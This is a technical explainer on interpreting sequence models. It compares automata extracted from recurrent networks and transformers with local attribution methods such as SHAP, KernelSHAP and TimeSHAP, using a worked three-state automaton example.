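# Combining extracted automata and rules with SHAP, saliency and attention to explain sequence models

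## Sequence models, automata and attribution scores

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes an ordered series of symbols, words or measurements as input. Speech recognisers, translation systems and chatbots all contain one. The model's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, often many millions of them, and a person can learn almost nothing from them about why the model gave a particular answer.

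Some researchers explain a sequence model by building a symbolic model that imitates the whole network. This can be a set of rules or an automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. Others take one prediction at a time and score how much each part of the input contributed to it. The scores may come from SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players; from gradient saliency, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input; or from the attention weights that some networks already compute as they process a sequence. Researchers try to combine the two approaches because they explain different things about the same network.

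### Recurrent networks and the hidden state

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries forward what it has read so far in a vector, the hidden state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, define such a network as a function that takes the current state vector and the next input vector and returns the next state vector. The oldest form, the Elman network, computes

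hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the vector that stands for the symbol at step t (its embedding), hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before that symbol, and training sets the two matrices and the vector b. The function tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The same matrices serve at every step, so a network of fixed size can read a string of any length. After the last symbol a classifier turns the final hidden state into an answer, for example "accept" or "reject".

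Elman networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and over many steps that signal tends to shrink towards zero, so the network learns little about how distant symbols matter. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s and deals with this through a second vector, the cell state cₜ. In the notation of Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, one step is

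cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ  and  hₜ = oₜψ(cₜ).

Here zₜ is new content computed from the current symbol and the previous hidden state, and ψ is a squashing function, usually tanh. The other three quantities are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same two inputs. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate iₜ how much new content to add, and the output gate oₜ how much of the result to pass to the hidden state.

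An LSTM can use a single cell to track whether the letter a has occurred. At an a, the forget gate drops to 0, the input gate rises to 1 and the cell takes the value 1. At any other letter, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the cell keeps the 1 however long the string is. A second cell can register a later b. Because the gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current letter, this cell can switch on at a b only when the first cell is already on. Training rarely produces cells this simple, but the mechanism is the same. The LSTM passes both its cell state and its hidden state to the next step, so Weiss and colleagues join the two vectors into one and treat that as the network's state.

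Transformers, which overtook LSTMs in language modelling after 2017, store vectors for every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) instead of keeping a single running summary of this kind. At each position, a transformer computes attention weights over the stored vectors and mixes them in those proportions. Some newer language models have returned to a form of recurrence. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) describe released models, such as Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, that interleave a few attention layers with a larger number of recurrent layers, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. In the Qwen3.5 models they studied, three of every four layers are recurrent.

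### Finite automata, and the example string

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. It starts in the initial state, reads a string from left to right, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

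The running example is an automaton over the alphabet a, b, c that accepts any string with a b anywhere after an a. It needs three states.

| State | Meaning | Next state on a | Next state on b | Next state on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | no a read yet | q1 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | an a read, no b after it | q1 | q2 | q1 |
| q2 (accepting) | a b came after an a | q2 | q2 | q2 |

The example string is aacb. The first a moves the automaton from q0 to q1. The second a and the c leave it in q1. The final b moves it to q2, and the automaton accepts the string.

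No smaller automaton recognizes the same language. Two states can merge only if every continuation gives the same result from both. Here, the continuation b gives different results from q0 and q1, and the empty continuation distinguishes q2 from the other two.

Like a deterministic automaton, a recurrent network with an accept-or-reject classifier has an initial state, a rule for computing the next state, and a classification for each state. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe it as a deterministic automaton whose states are vectors and may be infinite in number. Extraction methods try to reduce it to a finite automaton without changing its behaviour much.

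### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton computes a number for each string where a finite automaton gives only a yes or a no. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, define it by an initial vector α, a final vector β and one square matrix per symbol. For a string w with symbols w₁ to wₙ, the value is

f(w) = α · A(w₁) · A(w₂) ⋯ A(wₙ) · β.

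Finite automata are a special case. In the matrix for a symbol, put a 1 in row i and column j if that symbol takes the automaton from state i to state j, and a 0 everywhere else. With rows and columns in the order q0, q1, q2, the example becomes

```
A(a) =  0 1 0     A(b) =  1 0 0     A(c) =  1 0 0
        0 1 0             0 0 1             0 1 0
        0 0 1             0 0 1             0 0 1
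```

with α = (1, 0, 0), because the automaton starts in q0, and β the column (0, 0, 1), because only q2 accepts. Multiplying from the left reproduces the trace of aacb: the vector (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0) after the first a, stays there through the second a and the c, and becomes (0, 0, 1) after the b. The product with β is 1. For a string that the automaton rejects, such as bcaa, the same calculation gives 0. The matrix for c is the identity, so a c never changes anything, wherever it stands.

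The row vector in this calculation acts like the hidden state of a recurrent network. Each symbol updates it, but only by matrix multiplication, with no tanh or gates. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that weighted automata are equivalent to second-order linear recurrent networks. The vectors and matrices can also hold values other than 0 and 1. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds weighted automata from networks that classify text. The automata's matrices hold estimated probabilities of moving between states, and each entry of the final vector holds the network's average output in the corresponding state.

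### Explaining a model, explaining a prediction

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour on all inputs, and a local explanation accounts for one prediction. In *L2GTX*, a study of time-series classifiers, Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) see local explanations as the tool for inspecting and debugging single cases, and global ones for finding systematic patterns, biases and failures. An extracted automaton is a global explanation, while a local attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of one input. The view that the automaton is more readable rests partly on assumption. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that work using weighted automata as stand-ins for networks assumes the automata are more transparent, and that nobody had supported this with a formal argument.

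**Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which an extracted model and the network give the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat it as an accuracy score with the network's decisions in place of the correct labels, so an automaton that copies the network's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. A network that has learned too narrow a version of the example rule might accept only when a b comes one or two places after an a. The three-state automaton would agree with this network on 80 of the 81 strings of length four, all except accb, but on about 94 per cent of strings of length ten.

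An explanation is **faithful** if it reflects what the network used to reach its answer, whether or not it looks plausible to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot check faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need one.

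An automaton with high fidelity can still misrepresent why the network accepts a particular string. The automaton and the imaginary network agree on 80 of 81 strings, including aacb, which both accept. Either a is enough for the automaton, but only the second counts for the network, because the first is three places before the b. Scores that gave the two letters equal credit would be right about the automaton and wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg expect some mismatch of this sort from any explanation simpler than its model, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is, on which models and inputs, than collect counterexamples.

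### The baseline

An attribution method scores a symbol's contribution relative to a **baseline**, which is a neutral input or distribution of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as encoding what counts as the "absence" of a feature.

The string aacb shows how much the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is cccc, removing a symbol means replacing it with c. The automaton rejects cccc and accepts aacb, so the symbols share a difference of 1, and the final b must receive part of it because the string fails without that b. The automaton also rejects bbbb, so with that baseline the difference is again 1, but the final b matches the baseline and receives no credit, and all of it goes to the two a's. The baseline can also be a distribution over strings. The automaton accepts 33 of the 81 strings of length four, an average output of about 0.41, so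 measured against that average only 0.59 is left to explain.

A black image is a natural baseline for image models, but text has no equally obvious choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which uses gradients between a baseline and the input, calls for a baseline with a complete absence of signal. It recommends the all-zero embedding for text, while acknowledging that no actual word corresponds to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the embedding of a placeholder that stood for hidden words throughout that model's training. It objects to zero vectors because ordinary next-word models never learned to treat them as missing information. Two teams that choose different baselines can therefore run the same method on the same network and sentence and get different scores, without either making a mistake.

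### Comparing two lists of scores

Studies that compare attribution methods often ask only whether the methods put the symbols in the same order. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, answers this by going through every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both lists rank its members the same way round and discordant if they disagree, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

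Suppose one method scores the letters of the string acb at 0.3 for a, 0.1 for c and 0.6 for b, while another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both rank a and b above c, but they disagree about the order of a and b. With two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, Kendall's τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0 over many comparisons. On three items τ can take only four values, so one short string is weak evidence of how well the methods agree. τ also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, and it needs a correction when scores tie, as they may well do for the two a's of aacb.

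### What the path leaves open

The path q0, q1, q1, q1, q2 is a complete record of how the automaton processes aacb. The automaton would still accept if any other letter replaced the first a, because the second a would then move it from q0 to q1. Someone reading the path would naturally credit the first a and the b, though, because the state changes at those two letters.

Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, make this complaint about paths in general, writing that a path "provides a causal chain without isolating the necessary symbols". They look for minimal sets of positions whose symbols guarantee the verdict whatever symbols fill the other positions. The example string has two such sets, the first a with the b and the second a with the b, and the path identifies only one. Reading the path is even less helpful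 for larger automata. One in their experiments, built from 98 patterns for inspecting network traffic, has 30,590 states and about 2.75 million transitions.

With three states and four letters, a reader can find both sets by hand. A reader can't do this with a trained network, and an automaton extracted from the network may accept the same string for a different reason. So although the automaton shows how to process any string, it may not explain why the network accepted this one.

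## Automata extracted from networks and what they leave unexplained

Researchers extract automata from trained networks in two main ways. One is to sort the network's hidden states into groups, treat each group as a state of the automaton, and count how often each symbol moves the network from one group to another. The other is to use the network as an oracle, recording its outputs for chosen strings and building the smallest automaton that fits them. Both methods can produce automata that agree almost perfectly with their networks on simple artificial languages, but results on text and time series range from good to little better than guessing.

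### Grouping hidden states

When a recurrent network learns a language that a finite automaton can recognise, its hidden states tend to gather in small regions. In 1996, Omlin and Giles used this to extract automata by dividing each dimension of the state vector into equal intervals and treating each box in the resulting grid as a state. Their networks had eight-dimensional state vectors. With 50 dimensions, even two intervals per dimension make 2⁵⁰ boxes. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks with 50 or more dimensions, it often ran out of time and left unfinished automata, some with 100,000 states. Later researchers have often used k-means instead, which groups vectors into a chosen number k of clusters so that each vector lies close to its cluster's average.

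Suppose a network with a two-entry hidden state has learned the example language. Before any a, the state lies near (0, 0). An a moves it close to (1, 0), and a later b moves it close to (1, 1). Reading aacb produces five vectors, one near (0, 0), three near (1, 0) and one near (1, 1). K-means with k = 3 finds these three groups in the vectors from many such strings. The extraction method then counts, for each symbol, how often it took the network from one cluster to another. For a deterministic automaton, the most frequent destination becomes the transition. For a weighted automaton, dividing each row of counts by its total gives transition probabilities. The clusters that the network's classifier accepts become the accepting states.

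The choice of k matters. Suppose k = 2, and the vectors near (0, 0) and (1, 0) fall in the same cluster. When the network reads a b from this cluster, it sometimes stays and sometimes moves to the other cluster, depending on whether an a came earlier. Over all 81 strings of length four, it stays 65 times and moves 33 times. An automaton that always follows the more frequent transition rejects every string. Its fidelity is still 59 per cent, because the network rejects 48 of the 81 strings, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score. A weighted automaton built from the same counts would give aacb and cccb the same value, about 0.34, because it doesn't record whether an a has occurred.

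Weiss and colleagues tried seven values of k between 1 and 31 on each of their networks and kept the best automaton. This worked as well as their own query-based method on gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) trained on small languages. It did much worse on LSTMs and larger languages, and they don't explain why the two kinds of network differ.

Some recent methods avoid choosing k. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats two hidden states as one only when they lie on top of each other. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) links hidden states within a small distance ε of each other, then merges groups until every state has at most one successor for each symbol. If the merging produces a contradiction, the procedure halves ε and restarts. The resulting machine reproduces every recorded run, but no state has a transition for a symbol that never occurred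 in it.

### Text and time series

Gaps in the transition matrices are much more common for text than for a three-letter alphabet. Wei and colleagues extracted weighted automata from two LSTMs, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that flags toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They clustered the output probabilities after each word rather than the hidden states, using 40 clusters for the news and 20 for the comments. The news data contain 20,317 different words, and they estimate that about half of these occur no more than twice. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 or so rows in its transition matrix.

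They fill an empty row with an average of the same word's transitions from other states, giving most weight to states with similar outputs, and mix in some probability of staying in the current state. They then blend every matrix with the identity matrix, so that earlier words affect the automaton's state for longer. Finally, they run the LSTM on altered copies of the training texts, with some words replaced by synonyms or blanked out, to observe more transitions. The table gives the share of test texts on which the automaton and the LSTM gave the same label.

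| Treatment of the transition matrices | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rows left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Empty rows filled evenly | 60% | 86% |
| Empty rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| The same, blended with the identity matrix | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with altered copies of the texts | 84% | 94% |

Matching the LSTM on 84 per cent of news titles and 94 per cent of comments is a good result, since a random guess would match it on about one title in seven and half the comments. Both figures are also higher than the 77 and 86 per cent that Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) reported on the same datasets in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. But the first three rows of the table show how much the automata depend on the filling. For rare words, the news automaton contains mostly educated guesses about the LSTM and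 few observations of it.

Gupta, Qureshi and Longo (2024), in *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM*, used clustering to extract automata from LSTMs trained on time series. They used a technique called SAX to turn each measurement into one of three, five or seven letters according to its size, and trained the LSTMs on the letters. Their real-world data record Italian electricity demand over 1,096 days, with 24 readings a day. The LSTMs distinguished days in the colder half of the year from days in the warmer half with 94 to 96 per cent accuracy on test days. Gupta and colleagues then clustered the hidden states, usually into six groups, and kept the most frequent transition for each letter.

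The paper's four fidelity scores are 0.4756, 0.5244, 0.5305 and 0.5854, which correspond to 78, 86, 87 and 96 matches on 164 sequences. With two classes of about equal size, random guessing would match an LSTM on about 82. It would reach 96 or more about 2 per cent of the time, and the best of four such attempts would do so about 7 per cent of the time. So even the best automaton may match its LSTM only by chance, and its score doesn't support the abstract's claim of "high fidelity". The rule for choosing accepting states may partly explain the low scores. As the paper describes it, the rule picks the clusters in which sequences most often end, regardless of the class the LSTM assigned to them.

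### Querying the network

The other route uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails. If the language has a finite automaton and every answer is right, L* finds the smallest one in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

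For the example language, L* begins with the empty string and the strings a, b and c. The network rejects all four, so L* first proposes an automaton with a single rejecting state. An equivalence query returns the counterexample ab. L* then uses the counterexample's last letter as a test, checking whether the network accepts each string when b is added to the end.

| String read so far | Verdict | Verdict after one more b | State |
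|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject | q0 |
| a | reject | accept | q1 |
| ab | accept | accept | q2 |

Each pattern of verdicts becomes a state. Adding a letter to any of the three strings produces one of the same three patterns, so the table is complete and defines the three-state automaton. The process takes membership queries on 17 different strings, which do not include aacb.

The imaginary network with the narrower rule accepts only if a b comes one or two places after an a. It gives the same answers on all 17 strings, so L* proposes the same three-state automaton. Only an equivalence query can reveal the mistake, and nobody can answer one exactly for a recurrent network, because it has infinitely many possible hidden states.

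Weiss and colleagues published an approximate answer in 2018. They compare the automaton that L* proposes with a rough one made by dividing the network's state space into regions. They start from a single region and explore the two automata in parallel, shortest strings first. A conflict arises when one region corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton. In the narrow network, the a no longer matters after acc, so the hidden state may be back in the same region as the initial state. The three-state automaton, however, is in q1 after acc and in q0 at the start. Reading a b distinguishes q0 from q1, so the method runs b and accb through the network. The network rejects both, but the proposed automaton accepts accb. L* uses this counterexample to build a correct automaton with four states. The extra state means that the last a was two places back from the next symbol.

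If the network had treated the two strings differently, the error would have been in the regions, and the method would have split the region in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between sets of vectors. Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, but the two may still differ somewhere when the search finds no more counterexamples.

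Automata extraction works very well on artificial languages. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs on random languages whose smallest automata had ten states, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.8 to 100 per cent of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. In the extended study of 180 networks, every network with perfect test accuracy yielded an automaton that agreed with it on all the strings tested. The weakest group, LSTMs with 50 hidden values, had an average accuracy of 91 per cent. Their automata averaged 68 states, although the languages needed only ten, and agreed with the networks on about 90 per cent of strings.

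The region-based search for counterexamples also worked much better than random testing on balanced parentheses, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. No finite automaton can handle every depth, since it would have to count without limit, so L* produced a series of automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting. These reached depth eight within 400 seconds using the region-based search, but with random strings they stopped at depth two for a GRU and three for an LSTM.

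When a network has learned something messy, extraction can produce a large automaton, and sometimes an inaccurate one. One LSTM in the 2018 experiments, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method soon found that it also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. After almost three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that agreed with the LSTM on the training strings hardly more often than chance. Another network had to recognise the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. That language needs only seven states, but the extracted automaton had 118 and the extraction was still not finished. A network trained on simple JSON lists gave 441 states. The last two automata agreed with their networks on more than 99.9 per cent of sampled strings. Because L* proposes only the smallest automaton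 that fits the answers so far, Weiss and colleagues attribute the extra states to the networks' own complexity.

Extraction by queries has not scaled to ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues tried a weighted version of L* on the news and comment tasks and could not get it to run at that size. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for recurrent networks that choose actions when there are many possible actions and observations. Its method instead trains a second network, with a fixed number of discrete memory states, to imitate the first.

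### Transformers

Because transformers lack a running hidden state, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) calls its account of their state transitions a "simulation". *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) says that this method first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to the recurrent network's states. They think this intermediate network is unnecessary because a transformer that recognises a regular language must represent the automaton's state somewhere, and they look for it in the activations just before the output layer.

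Adriaensen and Maene extracted Moore machines from one-layer transformers. These machines, which other researchers have extracted from game-playing networks, give each state an output instead of marking it accept or reject. Adriaensen and Maene trained the transformers on seven small languages, using strings of length 32, and tested them on strings of length 100. The method recovered exactly the right machine in all three runs for five of the languages.

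The transformers learned parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones, only for short strings. In two of three runs the method still returned the correct parity machine. On long strings, however, the extracted machines matched the transformers on only about half of the last ten positions, averaged over the runs, which is what guessing between two outputs would give. The search examines short strings first, so it can stop before it reaches the lengths at which the transformer goes wrong. Someone who looked only at the extracted machine would conclude that the transformer had learned parity.

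Clustering can extract a plausible automaton even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, each of which makes certain visible symbols more likely. He grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters, counted the transitions between them, and measured the distance between the result and the true transition probabilities (0 would be a perfect match). When the symbols clearly indicated the hidden state, the distance was 0.114 for trained transformers and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 when he shuffled the cluster labels. With less informative symbols, training reduced the distance from 0.271 to 0.221. When the symbols carried very little information about the hidden state, the method did no better than random labels, although the trained transformers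 still predicted almost as well as possible. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for clustering methods, because some of the structure they find comes from the input.

### From the whole network to one prediction

Gupta and colleagues list a "Local Interpretability Gap" among the limitations of their automaton, meaning that it describes the LSTM as a whole but cannot explain individual predictions. They propose adding SHAP, saliency maps or attention. Some of the arguments for doing so are stronger than others.

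The best of them is that a path through the states doesn't measure contribution, as the three-state automaton's path for aacb has already shown. The four-state automaton for the narrow network shows this even more clearly. On the same string, it changes state at the first a, the c and the b, but not at the second a. Yet replacing the first a and the c with any other letters doesn't change the verdict, whereas the second a does matter, since the network rejects accb. A reader who credited the letters that change the state would be wrong about three of the four. Better extraction can't remove the problem, because this automaton already agrees with its network on every string.

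Weighted automata give the reader more detail. Zhang and colleagues follow the news title "recipes for health roasted leeks" through an automaton with 42 states. Before the word "health", the automaton is in one state with probability 0.89, and that state favours the topic "US". The word moves almost all the probability to two other states. One of these, which has probability 0.44, predicts the topic "health" 94 per cent of the time. This is close to a local explanation, because it shows what one word did in one context. But Zhang and colleagues chose the word themselves and showed only the three states it affected most. The automaton provides a matrix for each of the five words but does not rank them.

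Another objection is that the automaton's symbols are already abstractions, so it can't show what in the raw input produced them. This matters when the network takes raw numbers as input and only the automaton uses symbols. The LSTMs of Gupta and colleagues were trained on the letters, so two readings converted to the same letter are identical to the network, and the raw readings can't explain anything more about it. The conversion itself is a fixed rule that anyone can look up. The same is true of networks whose inputs are words.

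*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) offers a partial remedy by extracting automata whose transitions are labelled with intervals of numbers, such as "from 1.4 to 3.39", instead of letters. The method builds a tree from 1,000 recorded runs of a network and merges states whose hidden vectors point in similar directions. On seven languages of number sequences, fidelity ranged from 63 to 99 per cent, compared with 75 to 100 per cent on the corresponding languages of plain symbols. The user still has to divide the number line into classes beforehand, and an interval doesn't show whether the network responds differently to 1.5 and 3.3.

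For about one news title in six, the automaton of Wei and colleagues gives a different topic from the LSTM, so its path leads to an answer the LSTM didn't give. This failure is easy to detect by running both on the title. The LSTM also gets 19 per cent of the titles wrong, and people are especially likely to want an explanation for those. The two averages don't show how many of the titles the LSTM gets wrong are also ones on which the automaton disagrees with it.

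Agreement for the wrong reason, as between the three-state automaton and the narrow network on aacb, is harder to detect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a related problem in large language models, where researchers study an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. A stand-in that made the same predictions, or even had similar internal mechanisms, did not necessarily attribute its predictions to the same parts of the input. Language models are very different from three-state automata, but in both cases fidelity has to be measured for the kind of explanation one wants to give.

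Size is the weakest of the arguments, at least for a single prediction, because a string of ten symbols takes only ten transitions, however large the automaton is, and a program can follow them. Nobody can take in a whole automaton as large as the one for JSON lists, which has 441 states and 3,528 transitions. The news automaton is far larger, with about 1,600 probabilities for each of 20,317 words. Wei and colleagues find such rules hard to grasp, and they compute influence scores for words from the matrices. Even in a short trace, a state with only a number for a name means nothing to the reader. In the small example, q1 means "an a read, no b after it", and someone had to work that out. Doing the same for 441 states would take a long time, and some of them may have no short description.

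### What scores leave out, and when an automaton is enough

Gupta and colleagues also make the opposite complaint, that saliency maps and attention weights pick out important inputs but can't show how an LSTM moves from state to state. They are right, although they don't test this, and their automata are poor evidence of the LSTMs' transitions because they match the LSTMs only about as often as a coin flip would. A list of scores for aacb might give positive values to the a's and the b, but it would not reveal that bcaa, which has the same letters in another order, is rejected. Similarly, scores for thousands of correctly classified addresses might never have suggested that the email network would accept 25.net, which the query method found within seconds.

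Defenders of automata can go further and argue that a small, exact automaton already explains every decision, so scores add nothing. Anyone can run such an automaton on a changed input to see what would have happened. When a network has properly learned a regular language, extraction often yields an automaton like this. The minimal sets of positions from the previous section, the b with either a, then give a complete answer, so I see little need for scores in that case.

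The reply applies to few of the networks that people want explained. The text automata are not exact, and the method produced nothing usable for the email network. In such cases, running the altered strings through the network itself, as many local methods do, is safer because the results don't depend on the automaton's fidelity.

An automaton's answers on altered strings are not yet scores for each letter, even when they are exact. Of the eight ways to change a single letter of aacb, the three-state automaton still accepts the string after six and rejects it only when the b changes. Judged by single changes, the b gets all the credit and the two a's get none, although the automaton also rejects the string if both a's are replaced. Dividing the credit fairly requires changing letters in combination and a rule for sharing credit between letters that can stand in for each other.

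## SHAP for sequences

The simplest way to score a symbol is to remove it, run the model again and note how much the output changes. Researchers call this occlusion or feature ablation. It takes only n + 1 runs of the model for a string of n symbols. A baseline value usually replaces the removed symbol. In the example language, c is a good baseline because replacing a letter with c has the same effect as deleting it.

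On aacb, occlusion scores the four letters 0, 0, 0 and 1, because either a can stand in for the other. On aabb, which has a spare b as well as a spare a, all four letters score 0. Occlusion can also give too much credit. The narrow network accepts a string only if a b comes within two places after an a, so it rejects aacb if either the second a or the b is missing. Those two letters therefore score 1 each, a total of 2, although the network's output on aacb is only 1 higher than its output on cccc.

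### Averaging over all subsets

Occlusion tests each symbol only when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, also tests it when some or all of the others are missing. The symbols take the part of players who earn a payoff together, and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when the symbols in the set S keep their places and baseline values fill the rest. With N for the set of all n symbols, the score of symbol i is

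φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in output from adding symbol i to the symbols in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the symbols in S come before i when all the symbols are added back to a blank string one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a symbol's average effect over all possible orders, which is how *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines it.

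For aacb with baseline c, the blank string is cccc. As the letters return, the automaton's verdict changes once, when the b and at least one a are in place. In two thirds of the orders, the b returns after at least one a and completes the pair, so it scores 2/3. In the other third, the b returns before both a's, and whichever a returns first completes the pair, so each a scores 1/6. The c scores 0. The narrow network also accepts aacb, but the same calculation gives 0 to the first a, 1/2 to the second, 0 to the c and 1/2 to the b.

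The case for averaging over all subsets, rather than some, rests on a uniqueness theorem. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) consider explanations that add up one score per feature and require three properties. The scores must sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output when everything is missing. A feature missing from the input must score 0. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee named them SHAP values, for "Shapley additive explanations". Anyone applying the theorem must first decide what "missing" means.

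That decision can even change the sign of a score. Suppose a missing letter is equally likely to be a, b or c, so v(S) is the probability that the automaton accepts when the letters in S are fixed and the others are random. The last row of this table shows the resulting scores, worked out by hand from all 16 subsets.

| Method | First a | Second a | c | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
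| Shapley, baseline c | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley, random letters | 13/81 | 6/81 | −8/81 | 37/81 | 48/81 |

The last row sums to 48/81, or 1 − 11/27, because the scores are now measured from the automaton's average output of 11/27. The c now has a negative score, although a c never affects the automaton's state. The next table shows where the negative score comes from.

| Letters already fixed | Strings accepted, out of 81 | After fixing the c as well | Change | Weight |
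|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 21 | −12 | 1/4 |
| first a | 57 | 45 | −12 | 1/12 |
| second a | 45 | 27 | −18 | 1/12 |
| b | 57 | 45 | −12 | 1/12 |
| both a's | 45 | 27 | −18 | 1/12 |
| first a and b | 81 | 81 | 0 | 1/12 |
| second a and b | 81 | 81 | 0 | 1/12 |
| both a's and b | 81 | 81 | 0 | 1/4 |

The c in the third place scores below zero because a random letter there might be a useful a or b, which makes a c less helpful than an average letter. The negative score does not mean that a c counts against acceptance in the automaton. The two a's also have different scores now, because a random b could fall in three places after the first but only two after the second. If the first a is already fixed, fixing the second lowers the chance of acceptance from 57/81 to 45/81, since the second place can no longer hold a b.

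### Estimating the values with KernelSHAP

The SHAP formula uses the model's output for every subset of symbols in the sequence. The number of subsets doubles with each added symbol, from 16 for four symbols to about a million for 20. Weighted automata have matrices that allow an exact calculation in polynomial time. For most other models, researchers estimate the SHAP values.

The best-known estimate is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived from an earlier method called LIME. LIME runs a model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. KernelSHAP does the same with a particular choice of weights. It draws a sample of subsets, builds the sequence for each one by filling the gaps with baseline values, and runs the model on it. It then fits

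g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

by weighted least squares, where zᵢ is 1 if symbol i is present and 0 if it is missing. A subset with s symbols has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four letters, this is 1/4 for subsets of one or three letters and 1/8 for subsets of two. The empty and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the true output on the blank string and on the original.

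Lundberg and Lee prove that this regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every subset. With only a sample of subsets, the scores are approximate and vary from sample to sample. The regression still uses each model run efficiently, because every output helps to estimate all the scores. *An unexpected unity* found the regression much more accurate on decision trees than averaging over a sample of orders.

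### TimeSHAP and the fraud detector

Lundberg and Lee's method scores the entries of a single input vector, but a recurrent network's output also depends on the hidden state. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) discuss three ways to handle this in *TimeSHAP*. The first freezes the hidden state and alters only the latest input. On aacb with baseline c, this would give the b a score of 1 and ignore the earlier symbols. The second treats the hidden state as one extra feature, which would give 1/2 to the b and 1/2 to "aac" as a block. They chose the third, which alters the whole sequence and reruns the network from the start.

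TimeSHAP explains models whose inputs are tables with one column per event and one row per feature, such as the amount of a payment. To score an event, it replaces the event's column with average values from the training data. To score a feature, it replaces the feature's row, so the feature takes its average value at every event. The rest of the calculation is the same as in KernelSHAP.

TimeSHAP can also score single cells (one feature of one event), but a table with 60 events and 10 features has 600 cells. It therefore scores the events and features first, then gives separate scores only to cells in which both the event and the feature are important. It puts the other cells into a few groups. With two important events and three important features, this leaves 13 players.

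Long histories require a further reduction in computation, so TimeSHAP treats their older events as one player. To choose these events, it splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, starting with only the latest event in the newer part. At each boundary, it computes exact Shapley values for the two parts, which requires evaluating four subsets. It moves the boundary back until the older part's Shapley value falls below a chosen tolerance.

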